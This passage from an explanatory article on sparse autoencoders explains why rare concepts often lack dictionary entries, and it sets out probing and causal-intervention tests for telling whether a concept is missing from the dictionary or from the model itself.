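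Common features can also use up more than one entry each. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle, such as the months of the year, and only one entry can be active at a time. With 12 evenly spaced entries, the average error is about 2.3% of the feature's squared length, and a thirteenth reduces it to 1.9%. If the circle appears in 1% of tokens, the thirteenth entry lowers the average loss by about 0.000033, while an entry for a rare feature of the same length that appears once in 100,000 tokens lowers it by 0.00001. Ignoring the penalty, the circle would get about 19 entries before the rare feature got one. Features that vary along several dimensions can use far more entries, because each added entry covers a smaller part of their range.

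*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) cites an earlier study in which some entries in a larger dictionary captured information that the smaller one had missed, while others refined features it already had.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million dictionary entries, and found that the rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary needed to capture it. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, a third-party summary of the study, the model recognized all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* reports the study's conclusion that capturing rare concepts reliably would take dictionaries with on the order of billions of entries.

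Dictionaries of that size take a lot of compute to train. An alternative is to extend an existing one for a particular subject, as *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* does. In boosting, a second model learns to correct the errors of the first, so the new entries don't have to cover what the old dictionary already explains. Training on text from one subject also makes that subject's terms more frequent. If a chemical term appears once in a million tokens of general text but once in a thousand tokens of chemistry papers, an entry for it reduces the average training error a thousand times as much on the papers.

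*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested dictionaries for image models against labelled concepts. For one rare concept, a bird with purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved with the best-matching dictionary entry showed the feature. The paper concludes that the quality of a match depends on how often the concept appears in the data and on errors in the labels.

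Larger dictionaries did not always give better matches in that study. On one image model, scores for a variant called BatchTopK peaked at 512 entries and then declined, while scores for TopK kept improving up to 2,048. The researchers subtracted the score of an untrained sparse autoencoder from each result, because a larger dictionary has more chances to match a concept by accident. This correction is especially important for rare concepts, since an entry can match a handful of examples by chance.

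### Missing from the dictionary or from the model?

If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has no entry for a concept, the model may not have learned the concept, or the autoencoder may have missed it. The simplest check is to test the model directly, as Anthropic did with the London boroughs. A correct answer shows that the knowledge is somewhere in the model, but it may not be in the layer under study, and most dictionaries describe only one layer.

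Researchers can test that layer with a probe. They train a small classifier on labeled examples to predict from the layer's activations whether the concept is present. Unlike a dictionary entry, the probe doesn't have to compete with other concepts, and researchers can choose how many positive examples to include in its training data.

The results of a linear probe can depend heavily on how often the feature appears in the probe's data. Suppose two features that are either on or off share a neuron in opposite directions, and the common one is active in 10% of inputs and the rare one in 0.1%. On natural data, the best linear probe explains only about 1% of the rare feature's variance, because most of the variation in the neuron comes from the common feature. If the rare feature is active in half of the probe's examples, the figure rises to 74%. A probe with a ReLU explains 90% even on the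 natural data. This example extends one from Shi and colleagues in which the two features were equally frequent. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent, especially if the probe was trained on few positive examples.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical result in which a linear map can read, from a suitable random network with no training, whether any two of its input features are both active. Researchers should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe works equally well there, it may have found something the model never learned to use.

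Causal interventions along the probe's direction, like the swaps Huang and colleagues made for their comparison task, can show whether the model uses the feature. If replacing one London borough's direction with another's makes the model describe the second borough, the model uses that direction, even if the dictionary has no entry for it.

Another intervention tests the dictionary by replacing the layer's activations with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and asking the model the same question. If the model could name the borough before but not after, the reconstruction has lost something the model needs. If the probe's direction carries the missing information, restoring only the part of the original activations along that direction should bring the answer back. If the model still answers correctly with the reconstruction alone, several other dictionary entries may together represent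 the borough, or the model may get the information from elsewhere.

The table gives the most likely explanation when a dictionary has no entry for a concept.

| Does the model answer correctly? | Does a probe find the concept? | Does changing its direction alter the answer? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The dictionary missed the feature |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model uses a different direction or layer |
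| Yes | No | Not testable | The feature is in another layer, or this kind of probe can't read it |
| No | Yes | No | The layer contains related information that the model doesn't use |
| No | No | Not testable | The model probably never learned the feature |

The last row is the hardest to establish, because a different question or a better probe might reveal the feature. The conclusion is more convincing if the same tests detect the feature in a model known to have learned the concept, such as a larger model from the same family or a copy trained on many more examples of it. Without this comparison, the tests may be too weak to detect a rare feature.
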